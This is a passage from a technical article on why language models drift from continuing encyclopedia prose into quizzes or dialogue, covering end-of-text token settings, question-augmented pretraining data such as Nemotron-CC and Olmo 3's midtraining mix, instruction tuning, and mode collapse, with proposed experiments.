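The researchers stress that these rates do not describe ordinary use. Changing the source of random prompts raised the figure for Nemotron-Nano-9B from 0.93% to 54.5%. The study included no base models and no article openings, so it gives no rate for the river example either.

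Its more useful finding for an evaluator concerns what happens when the limit is higher. Eshra and colleagues repeated four of the estimates with thresholds of up to 100,000 tokens:

| Model | Reached 20,000 tokens | Higher threshold | Reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 100,000 | 11.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.93% | 100,000 | 1.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 65,000 | 0.23% |
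| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 32,768 | 0.76% |

Two of the figures went up, but the true rates can't rise with the threshold, because any output that reaches 100,000 tokens has also passed 20,000. The small estimates are evidently uncertain by a factor of about two. Even so, raising the threshold as much as fivefold did not make failure much rarer. The researchers conclude that outputs that fail to stop tend to run to whatever limit is set. The length of a quiz may therefore depend more on the evaluator's settings than on the model.

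### Why a switch tends to last

Once "Question" appears, the model is mostly predicting the text of a worksheet. Worksheets usually contain several questions, so each completed question and answer makes another more likely.

Eshra and colleagues printed an output that shows this with dialogue. About 240 tokens into its response to an unreadable prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote a message asking for an overview of United States history. It then answered the message and continued the invented conversation for nearly 19,700 more tokens, up to the limit. The researchers chose the example to illustrate a pattern, so it does not show how often a dialogue lasts that long.

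If the text never returns to prose and h is the chance of a switch at each paragraph, the share of continuations that have switched after n paragraphs is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With the illustrative 2% chance per paragraph used earlier, the chance that the model has switched to questions and answers is 18% after 10 paragraphs and 45% after 30, although the chance at each paragraph stays the same.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a continuation never returns to prose after it becomes a quiz. If a quiz had a 10% chance of switching back to prose at each paragraph, about 12% of continuations would be in quiz form after 10 paragraphs and 16% after 30, and the share would level off at 17%. An evaluator with a set of long outputs can estimate the chance of return by counting how often article prose resumes.

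### The end-of-text test

The test has two parts: rerun the prompt with the end-of-text token allowed, and inspect that token's probability just before the switch point.

For the rerun, the evaluator removes any minimum length, turns off `ignore_eos`, and keeps special tokens in the output. Top-p should be 1 and top-k unlimited in both runs, since either filter can exclude the end-of-sequence token. Everything else stays the same. Suppose 40 of 100 continuations switched to questions and answers when that token was banned, and 4 of 100 switched when it was allowed. The 95% Wilson intervals are 31% to 50% and 1.6% to 9.8%, far enough apart to show that the ban affected how often the model switched.

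A lower switch rate when the end-of-text token is allowed does not prove that the articles had ended when they switched. Suppose that at every paragraph break the model assigns a 5% probability to the end-of-text token and 2% to a question. If the token is banned, about 47% of continuations have switched after 30 paragraphs. If it is allowed, only about 25% have, because many articles stop before a switch can occur. Yet the article had only a 5% chance of ending at each break, so the typical switch interrupted an unfinished article.

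In the second part, the evaluator therefore cuts the saved text just before the switch point, gives it back to the model without the ban, and reads the probability of the end-of-text token. In vLLM, the setting `logprob_token_ids` returns the logarithm of this probability. If a model has more than one token that ends a text, the evaluator should add their probabilities.

Many documents end right after their last full stop, so the end-of-text token may have a probability of 90% there and almost none once the model has written a blank line. If a blank line separates the article from "Question:", a reading taken only at the switch point could miss the ending. It is safer to check every position from the last sentence of prose up to the switch point and record the highest probability.

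The evaluator also needs to know how much probability that model normally gives the end-of-text token when an article is finished. A hundred complete encyclopedia articles, cut at their true ends, would provide a baseline. If the probability doesn't peak at those ends, a low value before a quiz is little evidence that the article was unfinished. Two studies made similar measurements on other kinds of text. *TD-DPO* recorded the probability at the end of each reference reply and for 16 tokens after it. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) plotted it around the ends of medical reports and found a clear peak only in models whose training had included the end-of-text token in the loss.

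| Probability before the switch | Probability at the end of real articles | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The article had probably ended. If switches disappear in the rerun, the ban was keeping the text going; if a few remain, the model sometimes draws a question instead of the ending. |
| Low | High | The switch probably interrupted an unfinished article, so the ending does not explain it. |
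| Low | Low | The model has a weak stop signal. The test can't show whether the article had ended, and a person has to judge from the text. |
| High | Low | The reading is unusual for this model. Check the token number and the position before drawing a conclusion. |

If the raw output contains an end-of-text token immediately before the quiz, the evaluator doesn't need the table, because the model ended the article and the software continued past the ending.

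A high reading does not explain why questions were among the most likely alternatives. To find out, the evaluator can compare different continuations of the same ending. If most begin unrelated web pages, as in Li and colleagues' study, the quiz may be just one of many possible next documents. If most contain questions about the river, the training data probably included articles followed by questions.

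## Checking for questions and answers in the pretraining data

A few developers publish their training data, so an evaluator can search it for articles followed by questions. Others describe how they made theirs, and these descriptions show that developers now attach questions to web pages on purpose and in very large numbers.

### Textbooks, study guides and quiz sites

Ordinary writing often puts questions after exposition. Textbook chapters end with exercises, study guides put test questions after each summary, and many information pages end with frequently asked questions. Microsoft explains the extra text from Phi-2 by this pattern in textbooks.

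In other question-and-answer text, such as Stack Exchange pages, the question comes before the explanation. These pages teach a model what questions look like, but they are less likely to teach it to write questions after an encyclopedic passage. An evaluator searching training data should look for prose followed by questions, because counting question marks would not distinguish between the two layouts.

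Developers usually score web pages for quality and discard most of them before training, and the common scoring methods favour educational and question-and-answer text. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) compared two of these methods on a 2021 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, passed 8,103 pages from Answers.com and 5,129 from the flashcard site Brainscape, compared with 6,867 from Wikipedia. The other method, DCLM, uses a classifier trained on instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so it probably favours text that answers a question. It passed 64,831 pages from Stack Exchange.

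Each site is still a small part of the whole, since FineWeb-Edu kept about 5.2 million pages from the snapshot and DCLM about 7.3 million. A count by site also doesn't show how many pages put their questions after the exposition, so the natural supply of such pages could be large or small.

### How Nemotron-CC attaches questions to web pages

The supply of artificial ones is easier to establish. Nemotron-CC is a public dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens that the chip maker NVIDIA built from Common Crawl and released in December 2024. Part of it consists of web text with questions attached, which Su and colleagues made as follows:

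1. They scored every page with three quality classifiers, used the highest of the three scores, and took the best pages, which held 451.3 billion tokens.
2. They cut each page into segments made up of whole lines. A segment and the instructions sent with it had to fit within 1,000 tokens, because the model that processed them tended to oversimplify longer texts.
3. They gave each segment to Mistral NeMo 12B, an instruction-tuned model, and asked for up to eight questions with answers. The instructions called for several types, including yes/no, multiple-choice and reading-comprehension questions, and required the labels "Question:" and "Answer:".
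4. They removed incomplete results, shuffled the pairs, kept a number that depended on the length of the segment, and appended them to it.

If the short article about the Arvel went through this process, the result would look almost exactly like the river example, with ordinary reference prose followed by "Question: Where does the river rise?"

Many segments come from the middle of a longer page, so the questions often interrupt an article. A model trained on this data can learn that "Question:" may follow any paragraph. This is a plausible explanation for switches where the end-of-text token had a low probability, which the end-of-text test alone does not explain.

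The prose also doesn't indicate whether questions will follow. Each segment is a copy of ordinary web text, so a model can at best match how often questions follow such text overall. Suppose 8 of every 100 article-like documents in the training data have questions attached. A model with accurate probabilities would then turn about 8 of every 100 articles into quizzes, even if nothing were wrong with its training or the evaluator's settings.

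The length limit allows a rough check. Every segment is shorter than 1,000 tokens, so a model that learned from this data to switch to questions and answers should usually switch early. If most of an evaluator's continuations switch only after several thousand tokens of prose, Nemotron-CC is a poor explanation.

Text with questions attached accounts for 499.5 billion tokens, or about 8% of the dataset. A smaller version with only the best web pages and this question material has 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from the question material. These figures probably include the copied segments, since eight short questions with their answers would rarely be longer than the text before them. The questions must therefore take up much less space. The number of documents that end in questions matters more for format drift than the length of the questions.

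NVIDIA included questions and answers in Nemotron-CC to raise benchmark scores. Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, changing only the web portion of the data. The model trained with the smaller version of Nemotron-CC scored 59.0 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 53.4 for the model trained with web pages selected by DCLM. But the two datasets also differ in how their developers extracted and filtered the pages, so the 5.6-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the questions alone.

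A narrower comparison gave a smaller gain. Su and colleagues trained one model on eight copies of the best pages, and another on four copies plus synthetic text in place of the other four. The question material was one of several types of synthetic text. The average over ten benchmarks was 55.8 for the first model and 56.7 for the second. They suggest that fresh text may have helped, or that new styles may have taught specific abilities such as question answering.

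### Reuse in a German-English model

Because the dataset is public, developers with no connection to NVIDIA can train models on the same questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Soofi S, which a German consortium trained between March and May 2026. About half of the text pool for its first training phase came from three releases of Nemotron-CC, including the question-and-answer data. The developers left out the medium-quality pages and repeated the high-quality and synthetic parts two to six times.

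Soofi S is a base model, but it too was trained on instruction data from the start. The pool for the first phase contained about 1.57 trillion tokens of mathematics, code and general examples in an instruction format. Such examples made up roughly 73% of the tokens in the pool for a later phase, which extended the length of text the model can handle. Droste and colleagues write that such early exposure makes the later step to instruction tuning smaller.

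Some of the model's code data could make it more likely to write dialogue. Alongside real programs, the developers used synthetic conversations in which a teacher explains code to a student step by step. If an article about a programming language turns into a lesson with two speakers, an evaluator should consider data like this before assuming that the model has had chat training.

### Olmo 3's midtraining mix

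Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, provides the most detailed public account of question data in a base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by midtraining on a mix of 100 billion. Five sources in that mix consist of questions or instructions:

| Source | Contents | Share of tokens | Documents | Average length |
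|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit To Flashcards | Multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit discussions | 5.9% | 101 million | 58 tokens |
| Wiki To RCQA | Reading-comprehension questions that a Qwen model wrote from Wikipedia passages | 3.0% | 16.3 million | 184 tokens |
| Nemotron question-and-answer data | Web text from Nemotron-CC with questions | 5.0% | 10.6 million | 472 tokens |
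| Flan | Older academic test sets rewritten as instructions | 5.0% | 14.8 million | 338 tokens |
| Tulu 3 | Requests with assistant replies | 1.1% | 1.45 million | 759 tokens |

The average lengths are token counts divided by document counts. Together, the five sources make up 20% of the tokens. This is a low estimate for all question-and-answer text, because the mix also contains synthetic mathematics and reasoning data, some of which pairs problems with solutions.

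Questions are short, and the five sources account for about 61% of the mix by number of documents. When software ignores the end-of-text token, it makes the model start a new document. If the model followed the proportions of its midtraining data, that document would be a question or an instruction more than half the time, and a finished article about a river could be followed by a multiple-choice question on any subject.

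The average flashcard document is 58 tokens long, which is enough for a question with its options and little else. Training on such documents can teach a model to write standalone exam questions, but not to put them after an article.

Ettinger and colleagues explain how the Qwen model wrote the Wikipedia-based questions, but they don't specify whether the training text includes the passage before the questions. An average of 184 tokens would fit either a short passage with one or two questions or a longer list of questions alone. The benchmark results suggest that the passages are included, because the data helped mainly on tests in which the model reads a passage before it answers. The data is public, so reading a few dozen documents would settle this. It matters here because a Wikipedia passage followed by questions is the closest possible match to an encyclopedic continuation that switches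 to questions and answers.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how often questions follow prose. The mix has about 25 million ordinary web pages and scientific papers and 10.6 million Nemotron documents. If the Nemotron documents begin with their source text, about 30% of the documents that open as ordinary prose turn into questions. If the Wikipedia-based documents also begin with their source text, the figure is about 52%. Olmo 3 would probably switch much less often, because it had already trained on trillions of tokens with different proportions and because web pages don't typically open in an encyclopedic style. Still, the estimate suggests that a switch is a normal result of the data rather than a malfunction.

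#### Why the developers included it

Ettinger and colleagues tested most of these sources separately. In a typical test, they continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model that had received 10 billion tokens of web text.

The flashcards raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8. But they lowered the average on questions that require a written answer from 53.4 to 52.5, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 22.4 to 21.2. The Wikipedia-based questions raised scores on written answers by nearly 2 points.

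Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect of the Nemotron questions separately, so their result is better evidence of the questions' value than anything in NVIDIA's own paper. Compared with web pages from the top 5% by quality, the questions added 1.5 points on written answers and 1.9 on multiple-choice questions outside science and mathematics, with no difference on science. The other types of synthetic text they tried from Nemotron-CC did worse than natural web pages, and they left them out. These results give developers a clear reason to keep the format with questions attached.

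#### Overlap with benchmark contamination

Data contaminated with instructions is often contaminated with benchmark items too. NVIDIA did not remove test items from Nemotron-CC. Ettinger and colleagues searched the sources of their midtraining mix for benchmark items and found much of the overlap in Flan and the Nemotron data, including complete test or validation sets. They deleted the matches before the final training run.

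Droste and colleagues deliberately added paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks to Soofi S, and report that contamination affected four of those sets. If a drifted continuation contains a recognisable test question, the evaluator should therefore record both the drift and the contamination.

### Chat markers compared with blank lines

Ettinger and colleagues also tested different formats for instruction data in midtraining. Olmo 3's pretraining data did not include the special tokens of chat templates. The team trained otherwise similar models on the Tulu 3 examples with these tokens, without them, and with ordinary text in their place. The scores below are for GSM8K and for CruxEval, a test of reasoning about what a piece of code does.

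| Format of the examples | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| Without the special tokens | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Chat template with ordinary text as markers | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Chat template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

The model scored zero on arithmetic because it had begun to write the special tokens in its output, and the scoring software mostly failed to find the answers among them. Ettinger and colleagues then removed the template and separated the messages with blank lines.

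This is strong evidence that a small amount of formatted text late in training can change what a base model writes, even when the prompt contains no chat template. But the prompts were test questions, and a model would probably produce an assistant's markers more often after a question than after a paragraph about salmon fishing.

Olmo 3's training text separates a request from its reply with a blank line, so the two look like consecutive paragraphs. If the model switches to dialogue, it may write "Can you make this shorter?" as a new paragraph and then a shorter version of the article, with no label for either speaker. A search for "User:" or for special tokens would miss the switch, so anyone studying drift has to read at least a sample of the outputs.

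### How much instruction data developers mix in

Before Olmo 3 and Soofi S, researchers had already put instructions into pretraining data. *Instruction Pre-Training*, a 2024 paper, reported better results on later tasks from using synthetic instruction-response pairs in two ways. In one, the researchers mixed the pairs with general web text and trained a model from scratch. In the other, they used the pairs to continue training an existing model and adapt it to medicine or finance.

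The 2024 paper used only English. In *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) extended the method to English and Japanese and studied how much instruction-response data to include. They trained four base models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, for another 25,000 steps each on mixes of instruction-response data and raw text such as web pages and Wikipedia. The share of instruction-response data ranged from 0% to 100%. They then scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of conversational requests, using GPT-4o to grade the replies.

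Scores rose steadily with the share of instruction data, with the largest gain between 0% and 20% and little gain between 80% and 100%. Kodama and Oda conclude that about 80% is enough for nearly the best result. Olmo 3's 20% is much lower, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Ettinger and colleagues wanted a base model that was also good at code, mathematics and general knowledge, while models score higher on MT-Bench when they behave like assistants.

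Like the 2024 researchers, Kodama and Oda trained the models to predict the instructions as well as the responses. This matters for format drift because a model has to write a question before it can switch from an article to questions and answers. Training on the instructions teaches it to write questions, whereas training on responses alone only teaches it to answer them.

Kodama and Oda did not measure how the share of instructions affects ordinary continuations. A small share was enough for most of the gain on MT-Bench and might also be enough to make a model switch to questions and answers, but this switching may not increase along with the MT-Bench score. Their results for 0% are also uncertain because two of the base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, may already have learned from instruction-response pairs. The companies that made them have not disclosed their pretraining data.

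### Assistant transcripts on the web

Assistant text can also enter pretraining data by accident. Since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, people have posted large numbers of chatbot conversations online, and web crawlers collect them. A base model trained on these pages could learn to write like an assistant.

Refusals by base models offer some evidence. Three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. The Qwen and Gemma base models often used the phrases of a chat assistant, and each shared with its chat version the pattern of internal activity that controlled refusal.

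There are at least three possible sources for this behaviour, and researchers disagree about their importance:

- **Chatbot transcripts in web data.** These would explain the familiar wording. But LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT, and that model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version.
- **Instruction data added on purpose.** Alibaba has disclosed that it put instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models into the pretraining of Qwen2. Whether it did the same for Qwen 1.5, the version in the test, is a guess.
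- **Filtering.** Google removed unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data. With fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests, a refusal may become the more likely continuation. This can't be a general explanation unless LLaMA 1's data went through similar filtering.

The results for LLaMA 1 suggest that a model can learn to refuse from ordinary human writing, in which people often turn down requests. Newer data probably contributed the assistant's tone. LLaMA 1 may also have written worse text than the newer models, which would explain some of the difference in style.

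This evidence applies only indirectly to an encyclopedia article. Every prompt in the refusal test contained a request and labels or markers for the two speakers, so a dialogue was already a likely continuation. The same caution applies to a test in which the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 continued an opening line 150 times, because that line introduced a conversation between a human and a named AI assistant. Many of the continuations were plausible transcripts, so the model had clearly learned what assistant transcripts look like, though in some of them the "human" also wrote like a chatbot. Others turned into stories about AI or extracts from papers.

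If a model continues an article with dialogue, an evaluator can look for traces of real transcripts, such as a chatbot's name or an offer of further help. Such traces would make it likely that the training data included assistant text, but they would not show whether that text came from the web or from the developer.

### An experiment that could settle the cause

The work on Nemotron-CC, Olmo 3 and Soofi S shows that developers trained models on questions and instructions, and in Nemotron-CC's case on prose with questions attached. This training may not be why a model turned a particular river article into a quiz, because the same models also learned from textbooks and study guides, and the evaluator's software may have blocked the end-of-text token. Separating these causes requires changing the training data and counting how often the models switch to questions and answers.

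Ettinger and colleagues made two relevant comparisons, but they reported only benchmark results, not how often the models switch to questions and answers. In the first, they trained models on 100 billion tokens with and without instruction and reasoning data, and the average benchmark score was 50.7 with it and 48.8 without. In the second, one mix left out questions and instructions in favour of mathematics, code and reasoning, while another did the reverse. The model trained on the first mix scored 65.9 on written answers, and the other scored 72.5. Anyone with the trained models could give them the openings of encyclopedia articles and count how often each one switches.

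Another test takes less compute because it needs no training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo 3's checkpoints from the end of each stage, so an evaluator can compare continuations from before and after midtraining. If the switch rate rose from 1% to 10%, midtraining would be the most likely cause. But the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the questions, because large amounts of code, mathematics and reasoning data were added in the same stage.

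A decisive experiment would start several training runs from the same pretraining checkpoint and change only the placement of the questions. It needs three versions of the data:

| Version | Web passages | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | Included | Directly after the passage they refer to |
| Separate | Included | In documents of their own |
| None | Included | Left out, with more web text to make up the length |

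If only the model trained on attached questions switches more often, the layout is the cause. If the model trained on separate questions switches just as often, questions anywhere in the data are enough to cause the switch. If all three models switch at the same rate, questions of this kind are not the cause, at least in the amount tested. Wang and colleagues' retraining of Olmo-3-7B with edited labels shows that experiments on this model's training data are practical.

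The experiment should use a realistic share of Nemotron documents. If they and ordinary web pages each supplied half the tokens, about 72% of the documents would end in questions, given the average lengths in Olmo 3's mix. A model trained on that mix would probably switch to questions so often that a hundred continuations would be enough to show the effect. But few developers use such a large share, and a result at 50% might not hold at 5%. Running the experiment at several shares, as Kodama and Oda did with instruction data, would show how the switch rate grows.

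Smaller effects require more continuations. If p₁ and p₂ are the switch rates of two models, the number of independent continuations needed from each is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell a rate of 2% from one of 5%, the evaluator needs about 585 continuations per model, preferably each from a different article that was not in the training data. The evaluator must also allow the end-of-text token and turn off the chat template.

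Each version also needs more than one training run, because chance affects training as well as sampling. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice on the larger Olmo 3 model with different random seeds, and the two results differed by 1.3 points on mathematics. A difference in switch rates between two single runs could also be due to chance.

Finally, the evaluator should record the probability of the end-of-text token after each finished article. When questions directly follow a passage, the document ends after the last answer, so the training data contains fewer examples of prose followed directly by the end-of-text token. Attached questions could therefore cause drift both by making "Question:" more likely and by making the end of the article less likely. If the second effect is large, a developer could keep the questions and reduce the effect by adding complete articles followed directly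 by the end-of-text token.

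## Testing for instruction tuning and mode collapse

Instruction tuning could cause a model to write a quiz in two ways. The model may treat the opening of an article as something to respond to, or the training may have narrowed its output so much that a quiz is one of the few things it still writes. An evaluator who also has the base model can check for both by running the two models on the same openings.

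### How an article opening becomes a request

Instruction tuning adjusts a model so that each example reply becomes more probable after its request. For n pairs of a request x and a reply y, the developer minimises

−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a base model that might continue "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with "Give me a recipe for cake", as if it were writing a list of requests. Instruction tuning teaches the model to treat the first sentence as an instruction rather than a pattern to extend. But if every input in the tuning data is a request, the model gets no practice in telling requests from other text. It may then respond to a paragraph about the river Arvel as well, perhaps with a summary or a few questions.

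The linguists Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) encountered this when they built collections of machine-written text to compare with human writing. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, they gave each model the first 500 words of 500 English and 676 Czech texts. Without an instruction to continue, the tuned models tended to analyse the text, summarise it or answer questions about it, though the linguists do not report how often. They solved the problem with a system prompt (a standing instruction that accompanies the user's message) asking for a long continuation in the same style. The base models continued the text without an instruction.

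For one collection, which imitated ChatGPT's default settings, they also tried putting the request to continue directly before or after the text. Putting it before the text led to many refusals and only about half the intended amount of writing, so they moved it to the end.

A reply that immediately analyses the article is not format drift, because the model has not written any new exposition first. But the collections also include continuations by GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a tuned model that accepts plain text and was given no instruction to continue. An evaluator could search its English continuations for questions and dialogue. The source texts cover many genres, so the resulting rate would not be specific to encyclopedia articles.

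### How little training it takes

Hewitt and colleagues tested how much of this training a model needs before it follows instructions. They adapted two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, in several ways and compared each version with a normally tuned one on AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two replies to each request. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time, but the unadapted Llama model won only 2.4%.

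In the first experiment, they trained on 1,030 replies without the requests, so the model could learn what replies look like but not which request each one answers. The Llama version still won 43.3% of comparisons, and the OLMo version won 43.7%. The base models could apparently already match replies to requests. The untuned Llama model gave the correct reply a higher probability than a reply to some other request in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the tuned one. The untuned model rarely produced correct replies because it gave other kinds of text an even higher probability.

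The second experiment used models trained on requests and replies of a single kind. Llama models trained only on school mathematics problems won 23.7% of comparisons, and those trained only on poems won 22.9%, because they gave sensible answers to requests on other subjects. But models trained on chess games wrote chess games in reply to almost everything, and won 2.1%.

The mathematics models also often ended their answers to unrelated requests with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in their training data do. A model tuned on many exam questions might similarly add exam formatting to text on other subjects, but the experiment did not test this.

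In the third experiment, the researchers did not train the model at all. They multiplied its probabilities by those of a small hand-written model:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) rescales the results to add up to one. The hand-written model had three rules:

- Raise the probability of the end-of-text token steadily as the reply gets longer.
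- Change the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout. For example, make "I", "We" and the angle bracket from the template's markers less likely.
- Lower the probability of every token that the reply already contains.

With these rules, the Llama base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. It fell to 10.4% without the end-of-text rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule and 16.3% without the 15 token changes.

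The first and third rules resemble ordinary decoding settings, so a repetition penalty like the one in ad6398's Phi-2 runs may push a base model towards answering. A test for instruction tuning should therefore leave out such penalties. The experiment also shows that assistant-like output is weak evidence of instruction tuning.

These results are from 2024 and involve requests inside a chat template, so they do not measure how often a model turns an article into questions. The researchers also did not know whether Llama 2's pretraining data included instructions, but OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added any, gave similar results in the two training experiments.

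### What remains when the template is off

A tuned model differs from its base model in its weights, and normally also in the chat template around its input. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) separated the effects of these two differences using eight pairs of base and tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each pair, it tested the base model, the tuned model without a template, and the tuned model with one. A language model then checked each output for disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and claims of experience such as "I feel".

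On prompts that invited the model to describe itself, the average rates were:

| Type of statement | Base model | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Tuning tripled the disclaimer rate even without the chat template, so leaving out the template does not make a tuned model behave like a base model. The result doesn't always fall between those of the base model and the tuned model with the template, either, since claims of experience were most common in tuned models without it. An evaluator therefore can't use a tuned model's chat replies and its base model's output to estimate how the tuned model continues plain text, and has to run it on plain text too.

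The template also reduces variety. Kwon and Zou asked fourteen models to write a metaphor about time and took 50 samples from each at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. With the template on, most of the metaphors described time as a river or a weaver. With it off, the same models also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. Kwon and Zou plot the difference but don't quantify it. The weights were identical in both runs, so the template must have caused the narrowing.

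### The text-davinci-002 case

The idea that tuning causes mode collapse became popular through a case that was at first explained incorrectly. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) credits Janus with the earliest account of mode collapse in models tuned on human feedback. In 2022, Janus examined OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3. When asked whether bugs are real, the model repeatedly wrote that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while an older base model spread its probability much more evenly.

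Janus also raised the temperature to see whether tuning had merely sharpened the base model's probabilities. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense, so tuning had evidently done more than that.

The effect was weaker than the examples suggested. When someone else reran the question about bugs, about 36% of the probability went to an answer beginning "There", which usually led to the evasive reply. Another 38% went to "Yes", and 12% went to the plain statement that bugs are real.

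Janus first blamed text-davinci-002's mode collapse on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Janus later acknowledged in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 this way. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7.

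The correction did not entirely rule out reinforcement learning as a source of the collapse. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, and that probably very few, if any, came from base models. If some of those earlier models had already collapsed after reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have learned the same behavior from their outputs. OpenAI had not said how it trained the earlier models.

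A later comparison included text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That model did not collapse onto 97, and on one prompt the base model was the least varied of the three. There was no consistent pattern across the handful of prompts tested. One possible reason is that this kind of reinforcement learning usually penalizes moving far from the original model's probabilities, which ordinary fine-tuning does not.

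The comparison measured only how uncertain the models were about the next token. Users objected that text-davinci-003 was noticeably worse than text-davinci-002 at varying its poems. The result and the objection can both be true, because a model may vary the wording of each line and still write a cheerful rhyming poem every time. So an evaluator has to compare whole quizzes as well as token probabilities.

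### Where models lose variety during training

Newer studies use open models with published checkpoints from each stage of tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three lines of models. The "Think" models lost most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning, and the "Instruct" models in direct preference optimisation. The third line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept a median of 94% of the base model's variety.

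This is good evidence against blaming reinforcement learning in general. But on school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage in the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's variety, probably because it rewards correct answers and one solution method came to dominate.

Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference in three other series of checkpoints. He asked each model to name one item from each of 96 categories and counted how often its answer matched the most common answer from a panel of 105 models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of matches rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and was 58% and 57% after the two later stages. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer at all, since the base model received the questions as plain text.

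The base models already favoured the same answers. When he compared only the probabilities of about six common answers per category, the base models ranked the panel's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from controlled fine-tuning experiments. Supervised fine-tuning revealed and amplified convergence but did not introduce it, and prompting alone could make a base model converge in a similar way. A base model is therefore a useful comparison, but it may already favour some outputs.

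### Agreement between models and variety within one

Current models agree strongly with one another. In Parikh's study, the full panel of 105 models received each of 96 prompts eight times. When asked to name a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. People's answers vary more. In an older survey, only 31% named an oak first.

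Agreement between models is different from mode collapse in one model. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, while the most common answer in the panel was cheddar. Its answer never varied on that prompt, yet it differed from that of most other models. Finding the same quiz in the output of two models suggests that they are similar, but an evaluator needs repeated samples from each to judge mode collapse.

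The requested format can also change the answers. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated an earlier version of the test, with 31 prompts and 44 models, and asked for replies in JSON, a standard data format. The share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Parikh also scored how surprising each model's answers were given the other models' answers. The average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits; an answer that is one bit less surprising is twice as common among the other models.

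A model's repeated answers were almost as varied in JSON as in chat. The number of different answers divided by the number of samples averaged 0.39 in JSON and 0.42 in chat. JSON mainly made different models give the same answers more often. In some cases it replaced one fixed answer with another. For example, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in chat, but did so every time in JSON.

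The labels "Question:" and "Answer:" are also a format, and they might affect a model's choices in a similar way. A fair test of variety therefore compares a tuned model's quizzes with the base model's quizzes. If the tuned model's quizzes were compared with its article prose, any difference might come from the format.

### A hundred different quizzes

A switch from an article to questions is evidence of mode collapse only if the model has also lost variety. If a hundred continuations of the same passage about a river are all different quizzes, they show only a drift in format. Mode collapse is a plausible description if every quiz contains only the question of where the river rises, and the passage could reasonably have led to many other questions.

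A model that writes a hundred different quizzes has lost variety in format, because it no longer continues articles as articles. The switch rate already measures this loss. Calling it mode collapse as well would hide the difference between this model and one that writes the same quiz every time.

A general loss of variety makes quizzes rarer if they were unlikely to begin with, and more common if they were already the most likely continuation. In the earlier example, "Question" had an 8% chance of following the sentence about salmon, and sharpening the probabilities with a temperature of 0.5 reduced that to about 1%. If "Question" had started at 50%, with 30% for "The" and 20% for the end-of-text token, the same sharpening would have raised it to 66%. So if a tuned model often writes quizzes and its base model rarely does, tuning must have done more than sharpen the probabilities.

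### The base-versus-tuned test

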